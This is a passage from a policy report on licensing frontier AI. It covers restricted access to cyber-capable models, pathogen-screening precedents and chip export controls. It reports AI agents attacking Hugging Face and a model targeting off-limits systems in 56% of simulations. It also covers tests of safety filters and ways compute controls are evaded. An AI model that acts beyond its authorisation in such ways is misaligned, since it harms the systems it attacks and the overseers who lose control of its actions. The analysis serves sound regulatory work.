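**Court enforcement.** In another of Anthropic's options, the agency would have to sue before it could impose a remedy. An independent judge helps protect companies from officials with a grudge, and officials who must explain themselves in court are less likely to act on a rumour. But courts are slow. During a 90-day case, the grid model would bring in $4.9 billion and attackers could keep using it. The framework would therefore permit temporary orders when catastrophic harm is imminent. A model with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster might not meet that test, because the danger isn't imminent in the ordinary sense.

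A rule holding equally capable models to the same standard would have made the Fable 5 order hard to defend. By Anthropic's account, other models could do what had alarmed officials, so the government would have had to restrict those too or explain why it treated them differently. The rule would still allow different decisions about equally capable models, since one company may have better safeguards than another. But a company could use it to delay an urgent order by insisting that officials test its rivals first. The law should let the agency block the model it has tested and give the agency a short period to examine similar ones.

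Under the American AI Security Act, a model would be approved by default if officials missed the review deadline, so they could not block the grid model by ignoring its application. But when the agency is overloaded, default approval puts the public at risk instead of delaying the company. An agency that can run five 60-day reviews at a time can complete about 30 a year. If companies submit 40 models and major updates, ten will be approved without a full review or any decision that they are safe. A developer could also supply information slowly and wait for the deadline to pass. Pausing the deadline until the developer has answered would prevent this, and companies could pay for more reviewers through a common levy. Rushed reviews would remain a problem, as they were with drugs.

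An automatic expiry date on an emergency order stops officials from turning a suspicion into a permanent ban. If the Fable order had needed a judge's approval to continue past 14 days, the Commerce Department would have had to give its reasons by 26 June, the day Lutnick began to lift the order. But the danger can remain after an order expires. If an order lasted 30 days and the court needed 90 days to rule, the grid model would be back on the market for 60 days before the ruling. The judge therefore needs the power to extend the order when the evidence supports it.

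An expiry date on the whole statute is riskier. It would force Congress to check whether the agency had done any good, but a deadlocked Congress could let the power lapse just as models became more dangerous. Legislators can avoid most of that risk by making orders expire within weeks and the statute only after several years.

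## Restricting access to a single dangerous capability

A company can also release a model but restrict one of its capabilities to approved users. The developer of the power-grid model would sell it to everyone for programming and contracts, but only approved security testers could use it to attack substations. This is the narrowest form of licensing, because it covers one capability and one group of users. It is also much cheaper. If advanced cyber work brings in 5% of the model's $20 billion annual revenue, a 60-day wait for that work alone would delay about $160 million, compared with $3.3 billion for the whole model.

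That saving is possible only if the developer can separate the dangerous ability from the rest. Anthropic does this by offering the same model as the public Fable and the restricted Mythos, with different safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% on a test of scientific work and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, so the public model's safeguards barely reduce its performance on that test.

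### How companies decide who gets access

At first, Anthropic chose the users itself. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that for most of these organisations, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

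OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. Ordinary customers got Astra with cyber safeguards, and a small group of testers got its strongest cyber functions. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name them.

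Both companies now accept applications. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the help page for OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, as they stood around the start of December.

| Level | Who may apply | What it opens | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, analysis of malicious software, confirming flaws | Identity and a description of the work; two days |
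| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks and tools for them | Evidence of professional work, staff background checks; two weeks or more |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Joint review with the US government; no deadline |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models | Identity, intended use and risk |
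| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber | The same factors, for more advanced work |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations in Daybreak Red | A newer model built for cyber work | Separate approval and a verified security set-up |

Users may test only systems they own or have permission to test. Anthropic normally keeps their data to look for misuse. It bans some activities, such as extortion and physical damage, at every level. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

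Anthropic's own tests show how much the access levels differ. *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company gave its Opus 5.5 model ten multistage attack exercises, five times each. Without special access, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, four attempts succeeded. With Red Team Access, the filters stopped none and the model completed 34 (68%). Anthropic reports almost the same rate for the model with no safeguards, so on this test Red Team Access gives approved users nearly all of the model's capability.

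The 50 blocked attempts offer limited reassurance. By the arithmetic used earlier for audits, they rule out only a success rate above about 6%. The exercises also measured the model's skill at attacking systems, whereas a criminal would put effort into getting around the filters.

### Dangerous pathogens and DNA orders

American law has licensed access to dangerous pathogens for decades. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture before it may hold any of about 60 listed organisms and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola. The FBI screens everyone who would have access, using grounds for refusal set by Congress. Officials inspect the laboratories and approve transfers in advance. A laboratory must report any theft, loss or release immediately.

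The best-known study of the rules' burden on research is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010). Publications on anthrax and Ebola increased after the rules tightened in 2002, and research did not concentrate in a few institutions. But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much public money as before. The rules explain only part of that increase, because research budgets also rose sharply after the anthrax letters of 2001, and sudden increases in funding often produce less research per dollar.

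There is less evidence that the programme prevents attacks. Attacks are so rare that a decade without one proves little. Vetting also does not stop every insider. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had worked with anthrax for years, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people. He died before trial, and some scientists doubt the case against him. Approved laboratories also make mistakes. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an Army facility in Utah had been sending out live anthrax that it believed was dead, and nearly 200 laboratories had received some.

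Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests by comparing each sequence with those of known pathogens. If an order looks suspicious, they ask the customer who they are and what the DNA is for. Most large suppliers do this voluntarily. In 2024 the White House required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but a May 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace that policy. The burden on suppliers is fairly light because non-profits offer free screening software and most orders raise no alarm. It consists mainly of the staff time spent examining flagged orders.

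The effect of screening DNA orders depends on whether every supplier takes part and keeps its software current. In a 2024 test, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. The sales were legal, and the fragments were harmless by themselves. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins often escaped detection. After the screening software was updated, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

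For AI, these precedents favour checking both the user and the request. No background check would have caught the Utah mistake, and a check of the sequence did not catch the disguised orders. Checks also achieve little if only some suppliers carry them out, because a buyer refused by one can go to another.

### From company practice to law

A statute would first have to define the capability. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is too vague for a court to apply. A legislature could instead name a task, such as producing a working attack on a substation's control software without expert help. The statute should also require officials to review the list of restricted capabilities regularly, as they must review the list of regulated pathogens every two years. They should have to remove a capability once anyone can get it from a freely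 available model.

As in an audit, testers would then need to try the model without its safeguards, to see whether it needs a licence, and with them, to see whether the public version lacks the dangerous capability.

Anthropic's criteria for users are a reasonable starting point. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify with a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A licensing law should keep alternatives like this, or it will protect established firms from smaller competitors.

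The companies' programmes are weakest on appeals. Anthropic may withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days, but the rules describe no appeal. A laboratory denied registration under the pathogen programme has 30 days to appeal in writing. An AI licensing scheme would need at least the same right of appeal, along with written reasons.

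The law should also require users to report stolen credentials, and developers to report misuse by approved users. The Commerce Department cited Anthropic's promise to detect and report security risks in its letter lifting controls on Mythos 5, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). But Anthropic made that promise under pressure, and it does not bind competitors.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, offer a more complete scheme, though it is a preprint that no regulator has tried. Tier 1 is for learning, with open weights and anonymous use. Tier 2 is for research and business, with more identity checks as capability rises. Tier 3 is for frontier systems, available only to vetted organisations that accept logging. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would assign each system to a tier:

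T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

The four terms are the tiers indicated by the system's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The system goes into the highest of these tiers. If the grid model scores 3 for capability and 2 for everything else, the whole model goes into Tier 3, and ordinary programmers lose access to it along with the attackers.

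A legislature could correct this by scoring each function separately, with programming in Tier 2 and attacks on substations in Tier 3. But the autonomy score would still push a system towards Tier 3 if it works for long periods with delegated authority, however harmless its task, and many programming agents now work that way. The scheme also requires access to narrow as risk rises but doesn't specify by how much, so an official couldn't use it to decide whether 200 organisations or 200,000 should qualify, and it includes no appeal. Toh and Jain do acknowledge that restricting access concentrates capability in fewer hands.

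### When attack and defence use the same skill

According to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, GPT-6 Cyber helped OpenAI's researchers create working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The work also produced proposed fixes. Engineers often have to exploit a flaw to prove that it matters, so filters that block every exploit also block some defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that frontier models were refusing a large share of many defenders' requests.

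A lower level of access may not help them much. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* (Shivam, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal test of advanced cyber requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Since a request looks the same whoever sends it, most of the protection has to come from vetting the user.

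Vetting works best for small groups. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is malicious and the checks reject 90% of those. If 2,500 people apply for the highest level, officials should expect to admit 0.25 malicious users, or an average of one for every four groups of that size. If 300,000 apply, they should expect to admit 30. Anthropic has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At that scale, monitoring users after approval matters more than vetting their applications.

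### When the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't check who uses it. Toh and Jain cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large Meta model for under $200. A licence can therefore restrict a capability only if the developer leaves it out of the model or keeps the weights private.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data looks possible for some biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material on dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models' other abilities did not noticeably suffer, and the models resisted long attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. But they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. The method is much less promising for the grid model, because that model's skill at attacking software comes largely from its skill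 at writing software.

Restricting a closed model can still give defenders a head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. The value of the head start depends on how many flaws defenders repair in that time. By Anthropic's count, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, or about 32,000 a month. If they had fixed 20,000 a month, about 49,000 known flaws would have remained at the end of July. Anthropic says defenders are now held up by checking and repairing flaws rather than by finding them.

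Once criminals have comparable open-weight models, restricting access may mainly hinder defenders. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue already put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use such models with the safeguards removed.

### When the danger is loss of control

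Licensing users does almost nothing to stop a model from acting without permission. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working for OpenAI, which would have passed any background check. In its account of Astra, OpenAI distinguishes misuse by customers from unauthorised actions by the model, and says the second danger exists during development as well as after release.

Loss of control can result from planning, programming and persistence rather than from any single function, and customers also pay for these abilities. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted off-limits systems in 56% of tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. A licence based on capability would therefore have restricted the better-behaved model more.

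A capability licence can add to this risk. Shivam reports that the models behind the Hugging Face attack were set to refuse fewer cyber requests, as are the models that approved defenders receive. Anthropic requires its higher-level users to control outgoing network connections, and OpenAI has added monitoring to GPT-6 Cyber. A law should make such safeguards a condition of the licence, but it would still need separate rules for models inside the developer's own laboratory.

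### Who is left out

When a company decides which defenders get access to a restricted model, it is also choosing among its own customers and competitors. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Anthropic sells a scanner that runs on Mythos 5.2, while outside security firms need Anthropic's approval for each product they build on the restricted models. This does not show that either company has favoured itself, but applicants who suspect favouritism have no independent body to ask.

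The first 50 or so Glasswing partners were mostly American companies, and Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026). A small hospital outside the programme benefits from its suppliers' software repairs only if it installs the updates before criminals study them to find the original flaws. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told SC Media that updates may soon arrive faster than many organisations can handle. Anthropic has since softened contract terms that limited what partners could tell outsiders about flaws, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

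A ministry has no product to sell, and it may know from intelligence reports that an applicant is a front for a hostile state. But it answers to its own country. When the Commerce Department began restoring access to Mythos 5 in June, it cleared American institutions first. Semafor reported that European officials resented depending on Washington's decisions. The US government had also objected to a partner it thought too close to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. A European grid operator that wants Anthropic's highest level of access still has to pass a review involving the US government.

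Mistaken refusals are as hard to see here as in drug approval. If officials reject a competent defender and criminals later break into the hospital she would have protected, probably nobody will connect the two events. Regulators could make these mistakes easier to detect by publishing how many applicants they refuse, broken down by country and size of organisation, and by having a second team re-examine a random sample of refusals.

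## Controls on computing power

Controls on who may buy, rent or use AI chips in large numbers could prevent some dangerous models from being trained, which no review of a finished model can do. They could also constrain a company that trains a dangerous model for itself, since it would still need chips, often tens of thousands of them. Vetting a model's users does not address that case.

### Why chips attract regulators

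Much of the case for compute controls comes from a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry and colleagues. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises three of its points. Training runs are detectable because they need buildings full of equipment that uses a great deal of electricity, governments can deny people access to the chips, and officials can count chips and estimate how many operations they perform. Data and algorithms are much harder to control, since anyone can copy a file and an employee can take a training method to a new job.

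The supply chain is also very concentrated, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out with the help of the same 2024 paper. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A few governments can therefore monitor most of the world's production. (Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival.)

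These facts show that governments can control chips, but not that controlling them prevents harm. The chips that trained the power-grid model could just as well have trained a harmless one.

### How many chips a training run needs

The number of chips, n, in a training run is

n = C ÷ (s × t)

where C is the training compute, s is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is 40% of the full speed of the chip in the earlier examples. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

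| Training compute | Chips needed for 90 days | Approximate power | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 32 megawatts | $139 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 3.2 megawatts | $14 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.3 megawatts | $1.4 million |

The power figures use Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 draw about 10 megawatts. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than this but may miss smaller ones. A site that can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would draw about three times as much, so it would be hard to hide. The 320 chips needed for a run of 10^24 operations would fit in one large room of an ordinary office building.

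A developer could also train a large model on fewer chips over a longer period. With 10,000 chips, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 289 days instead of 90. A company might lose its place in the market by waiting that long, but a government building a weapon might accept the delay.

Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It found the buildings that housed 15% of the total, but it looked only for large sites. If 1% of the other 4.5 million chips were in hidden data centres, that 1% would be enough for one 10^26 run or about 140 runs of 10^24.

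Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of a control system to fail as dangerous models come to need less compute. They think inspectors could still track new chips from the factory and supervise known data centres. Their analysis leaves out law, cost and national sovereignty, any of which could stop such a system. But it gives governments a good reason to start tracking early, since somebody may later have to find every untracked chip sold now.

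### Export licences

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The first limits depended partly on how fast chips exchanged data, so Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, made versions with slower connections for Chinese customers. A year later BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to discourage resale to China.

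The Biden administration tried a much broader system in January 2025. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement, with an exception for 18 allies and partners, and a cap for many other countries. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Export licences have been in use longer than any other compute control. Their main weakness is that officials approve a sale, but the chip keeps working for years afterwards. Ansari notes that the controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and detect its movement through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. A buyer can resell chips through intermediaries, or install them where they are legal and rent them to a customer who could not have bought them.

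### Identity checks and reports of large training runs

Cloud providers rent out computing power and already record who uses how many chips, and for how long, so that they can bill for it. Ansari considers these records usable for oversight now. Identity checks on customers would need a little more work, mainly because providers would have to share information with one another.

One proposal, by the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, would have each provider add up a customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and raise a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a legal threshold. A 10^26 run takes about 69 million chip-hours at the speed assumed above. If a customer split it evenly among ten providers, each would see 6.9 million, and a warning set at half the threshold would never go off. Splitting a run this way makes it less efficient, because chips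 in distant buildings exchange data slowly. A customer can avoid that problem by using several shell companies at one provider, unless the provider checks who owns them.

The United States briefly required reports on large training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered developers that trained models with more than 10^26 operations and cloud providers with clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that cluster threshold would take about 100,000 of the chips in this example running at full speed, three times as many as a 10^26 run needs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Compute thresholds still depend on figures that developers supply, and Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check them.

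Software could help by recognising AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, it did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most alarms would be false if unreported training runs were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 large computing jobs are unreported training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would flag 95 of the unreported runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works when customers disguise what they are doing.

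### Locating chips and limiting them from inside

A government that licenses a sale of chips to Singapore would want to check that they are still there. One proposed method sends a signal from a trusted computer to the chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the trusted computer is in Singapore, such a chip cannot be in mainland China. The method fails if somebody copies the chip's secret identity key to another machine. If the owner disconnects the chip, it sends no reply, but that is at least a reason to inspect.

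The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia belongs to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the chips' location for government audits. Legislators should treat the group's warnings about feasibility with some scepticism, although software that works for honest customers may not stop a determined smuggler.

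Mechanisms built into the chip could go further and limit what it does. Ansari compares three designs for counting a chip's operations:

- **Existing counters.** Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, data traffic and power use. Adapting these counters would be cheap, but engineers made them for finding faults, and an owner may be able to alter the readings.
- **Thousands of small security blocks.** Each block would check a digital licence and subtract from a usage allowance. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but they would sit exposed across the chip.
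- **A separate guard processor.** This would sit in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip and monitor everything going in and out. It would be easier to protect, but one successful attack would defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

The more secure designs, which an international treaty would most need, are the furthest from being ready, and none has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough chips have the mechanism. If work began now, the mechanism would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chips sold before then would lack it, and by then other countries may have learned to make advanced chips.

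Ansari also argues that these mechanisms don't have to be unbreakable. Nuclear inspectors use seals that show when somebody has opened a container, and chips could likewise reveal tampering. Detecting tampering is a more realistic aim than making it impossible, but it requires a country to let inspectors in.

### The H200 decision

American controls on chip exports to China are a useful test of targeted licensing because they have been under strong commercial and political pressure. The export controls cover one class of product, a limited list of destinations and very few sellers. Although they protect national security in general, and not only against the severe risks that concern AI regulators, a licensing system for frontier models would face similar pressure.

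In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained off limits. In return, the government would take 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

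By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Lau and colleagues take this figure from licensing records that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released in November. Tencent could buy 150,000 of these chips and Alibaba half as many, although the Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. If every chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 880,000 of them could carry out about 27 training runs of 10^26 operations at once. Their owners would probably use many of the chips to serve customers, however.

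None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 sales to China. The records are therefore evidence only of what officials were willing to permit.

The revenue share is a poor feature in any licence meant to prevent harm. If the chips sold for an assumed $25,000 each and the same share applied to all of them, sales would total $22 billion and the government would collect $5.5 billion. An official who refused the licences would give up that money, a conflict of interest similar to the one credit-rating agencies had.

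Gupta and Reddie argue that the controls were easy to reverse because the government had never defined which uses of AI they were meant to prevent. The debate could then turn to sales and competitiveness without anyone having to show that the danger had passed. They are right that a clear purpose would have forced officials to explain themselves, but it would not necessarily have stopped a president with wide legal discretion.

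Nvidia's lobbying and the policy change are well documented. Whether they amount to regulatory capture depends on whether the sales were against the public interest, which is disputed. In his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang maintained that the United States benefits when the world builds its AI on American technology. Nvidia also benefits, but the claim could still be true.

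### Megaspeed and the problem of enforcement

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer. It faces unproven allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China, and the Justice Department is investigating. On 3 December Huang told the committee that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). But he accepted that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, and attributed the diversion to "our customers’ customers’ customer".

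The system reacted slowly. Huang said he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed sometime in 2024. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025. Huang said this followed blocked attempts to inspect some shipments. Five months later, he told an interviewer that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China.

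Commerce Department agents had spent months on the Megaspeed case. According to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise, the department passed it to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms it names, until 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. It added six other companies in Southeast Asia at the same time.

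Even if Megaspeed did nothing wrong, 17 months is too long for officials to decide whether a large buyer is a risk. A seller's inability to inspect its own shipments is an early warning, so the law should require the seller to tell the government within days. Commerce could then suspend deliveries while it investigated and give the buyer a prompt hearing. Huang says no company can stop smuggling alone and government and industry must work together. This is reasonable, although it also makes smuggling look less like Nvidia's problem.

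### The November rule on rented computing

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS released an interim rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how fast chips can calculate, to a company headquartered in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and it also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets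 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import more than twice that amount each year without an individual licence.

At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and just under 10^25 in a year. The rule therefore leaves Chinese companies too little unlicensed capacity at one site for a 10^26 run. But training the small distilled model that could attack substations took 1.8 × 10^24 operations, or about 580 chips for 90 days, so a Chinese company could still rent enough computing power to train it.

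A company might try to reach 10^26 by renting from 43 data centres, each just below the limit. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule adds together linked data centres that share a workload. Splitting the work this way would therefore not avoid the limit, but BIS would still have to discover that the centres were linked.

The rule makes suppliers do much of the checking. They must keep records of how a foreign data centre vets its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre withholds that information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This is a sensible way to deal with long chains of customers, because suppliers can no longer protect themselves by not asking who those customers are.

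The rule also covers chips already in use. Data centres that were renting more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter files monthly reports. The rule excludes systems that recommend products or videos, although the same chips could train a frontier model at night. An operator must notify BIS to use the exclusion, but someone would still have to check how the chips were being used.

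The legal basis is doubtful for one of the same reasons as the June order against Claude Fable 5, since BIS had earlier treated rented computing power as outside its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, the House-passed bill to extend its authority. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now claims a 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies. If so, companies that relied on the government's advice may have been breaking the law for three years. Congress could settle the question by passing the bill.

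BIS (2026) also announced that it had not written the rule itself and attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. If WilmerHale is right, BIS may not have wanted the rule it must enforce.

### What Congress may add

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill. He was the last leader whose approval the sponsors needed, Eastland reports. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not passed this one by 4 December, and the White House could still press for changes.

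Besides the Chip Security Act, the package includes the MATCH Act, which would tighten limits on chip-making equipment. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply the controls to foreign companies such as ASML. An earlier version would have barred those companies from servicing some machines in China, but the current one would let them do so with American permission.

The third bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, deals most directly with political pressure. As introduced, it would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could have blocked them by joint resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). This would have been a weak check because the president can veto a joint resolution, so opponents of a sale he supported would have needed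 two-thirds of both houses to block it.

The current version would instead ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. A November draft would have made the ban permanent. A statutory ban is harder to bargain away than a licence, because the president cannot lift it at a chief executive's request, but it is also slower to correct if it proves mistaken. An 18-month limit is a reasonable compromise, though it gives companies a target date for lobbying to end the ban.

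In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill. The Act would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at the hearing that the company had spent $5 million fighting it. Nvidia's position is weaker now. Senators have authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. But Congress's new interest in enforcement followed a scandal, and enforcement of a licensing system should not depend on one.

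### What chip controls miss and what they may cost

Export controls don't address the incidents that have alarmed people most in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside an American company, so export controls would not have prevented the attack. Chip controls address that kind of danger only if they also apply domestically, for instance by requiring companies to report training runs before they start.

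**Efficiency gains** will weaken any control based on quantity. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a model that first took 32,000 chips for 90 days will need about 5,400 chips a year later, too few for satellites to find reliably. After a little over two years it will need 750, which Chinese companies are allowed to rent without a licence. Chip controls can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it. Like restrictions on access, they mainly give defenders a head start.

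Some of the danger also comes from the computation used to run models. A model with 500 billion active parameters needs about 10^12 operations to produce one token, so a chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second could produce 400 tokens a second. If each agent produced 50 tokens a second, 700 agents, about as many as attacked Hugging Face, would need roughly 90 chips. The real number would be higher because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, but still far too small to attract attention.

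This objection is much stronger against reports of training runs than against export controls, because a country with few chips can neither train many models nor run many copies of them. Monitoring use directly would fill part of the gap. In his later paper on this subject, Ansari finds that commercial technology already supports 15 of 20 possible mechanisms, but that none works adequately against a capable state running its own models.

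The lower the computing threshold for identity checks, the more customers would be monitored. Renting the hardware for a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, so checks at that level would affect a few large companies that expect scrutiny anyway. At 10^24 operations, the cost is $1.4 million, and the checks would reach universities and start-ups. Recording how many chip-hours a customer uses reveals little about their work. Monitoring individual requests to a model could reveal medical questions or trade secrets, so it needs a far stronger justification.

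Compute controls can also concentrate power. Gupta and Reddie argue that the controls ration access by wealth and alliances rather than demonstrated risk, and leave poorer countries dependent on foreign providers. Nvidia's location software gives one company a view of its customers' data centres around the world. Limits built into chips would be more worrying, because whoever held the digital keys could slow or shut down other people's computers. A hostile government might steal the keys, or a friendly one might use them in a trade dispute. Reporting and location checks carry much less of this risk, so there is good reason to try them first.

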